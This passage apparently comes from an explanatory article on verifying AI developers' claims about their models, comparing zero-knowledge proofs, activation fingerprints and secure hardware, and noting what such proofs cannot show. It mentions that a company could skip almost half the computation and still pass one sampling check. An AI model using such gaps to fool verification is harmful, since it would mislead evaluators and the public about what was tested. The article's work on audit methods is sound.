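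The alternatives have other weaknesses. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choices, and costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, so it suits models that are already public. Song's system checks the ordinary model by sampling parts of the calculation. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half the work and still pass.

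*TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), describes a method that needs less computation and records fingerprints of a model's internal activity while it answers. Song notes that such methods work when the person checking has the model's weights, which a company's customers don't. They could suit an evaluator working inside the company.

Secure hardware avoids most of the extra computing. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and use a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement identifying that program. Readers must then trust the manufacturer to have protected its keys and left no way into the sealed area. That trust may be reasonable, since a chip maker has less at stake in a model's safety score than the company that trained the model does.

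### What the proof leaves out

These methods could be most useful for establishing whether a company has released the same model it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verifying claims about AI, makes this point about outside audits, whose results may no longer hold if the company has since modified the model. Such a proof might have settled the argument about Google's Deep Think, which Google said ran on a model it had already tested. Google could have published a fingerprint of the tested model and proved that Deep Think's answers came from it.

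But a proof about a model's weights doesn't cover the filters around the model. It would not have revealed that Anthropic had switched off its bioweapon filters for contractors, because the weights were the same either way. The public also wouldn't learn anything about a model that a company uses only internally, unless someone inside the company could request proofs and publish them.

A company could in principle go further and prove that its model scored 12% on a secret set of questions, without revealing the questions or the weights. But the proof would be just as valid if the questions had nothing to do with making weapons, or if the company had given the model only one attempt and no tools. It also wouldn't show how many other tests the company had run and left unreported.

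Someone would still have to read the questions and judge whether they were good. But if she had a proof of the score, she wouldn't have to trust the company about which model it had tested or how well the model had done, and could spend her time on the questions.
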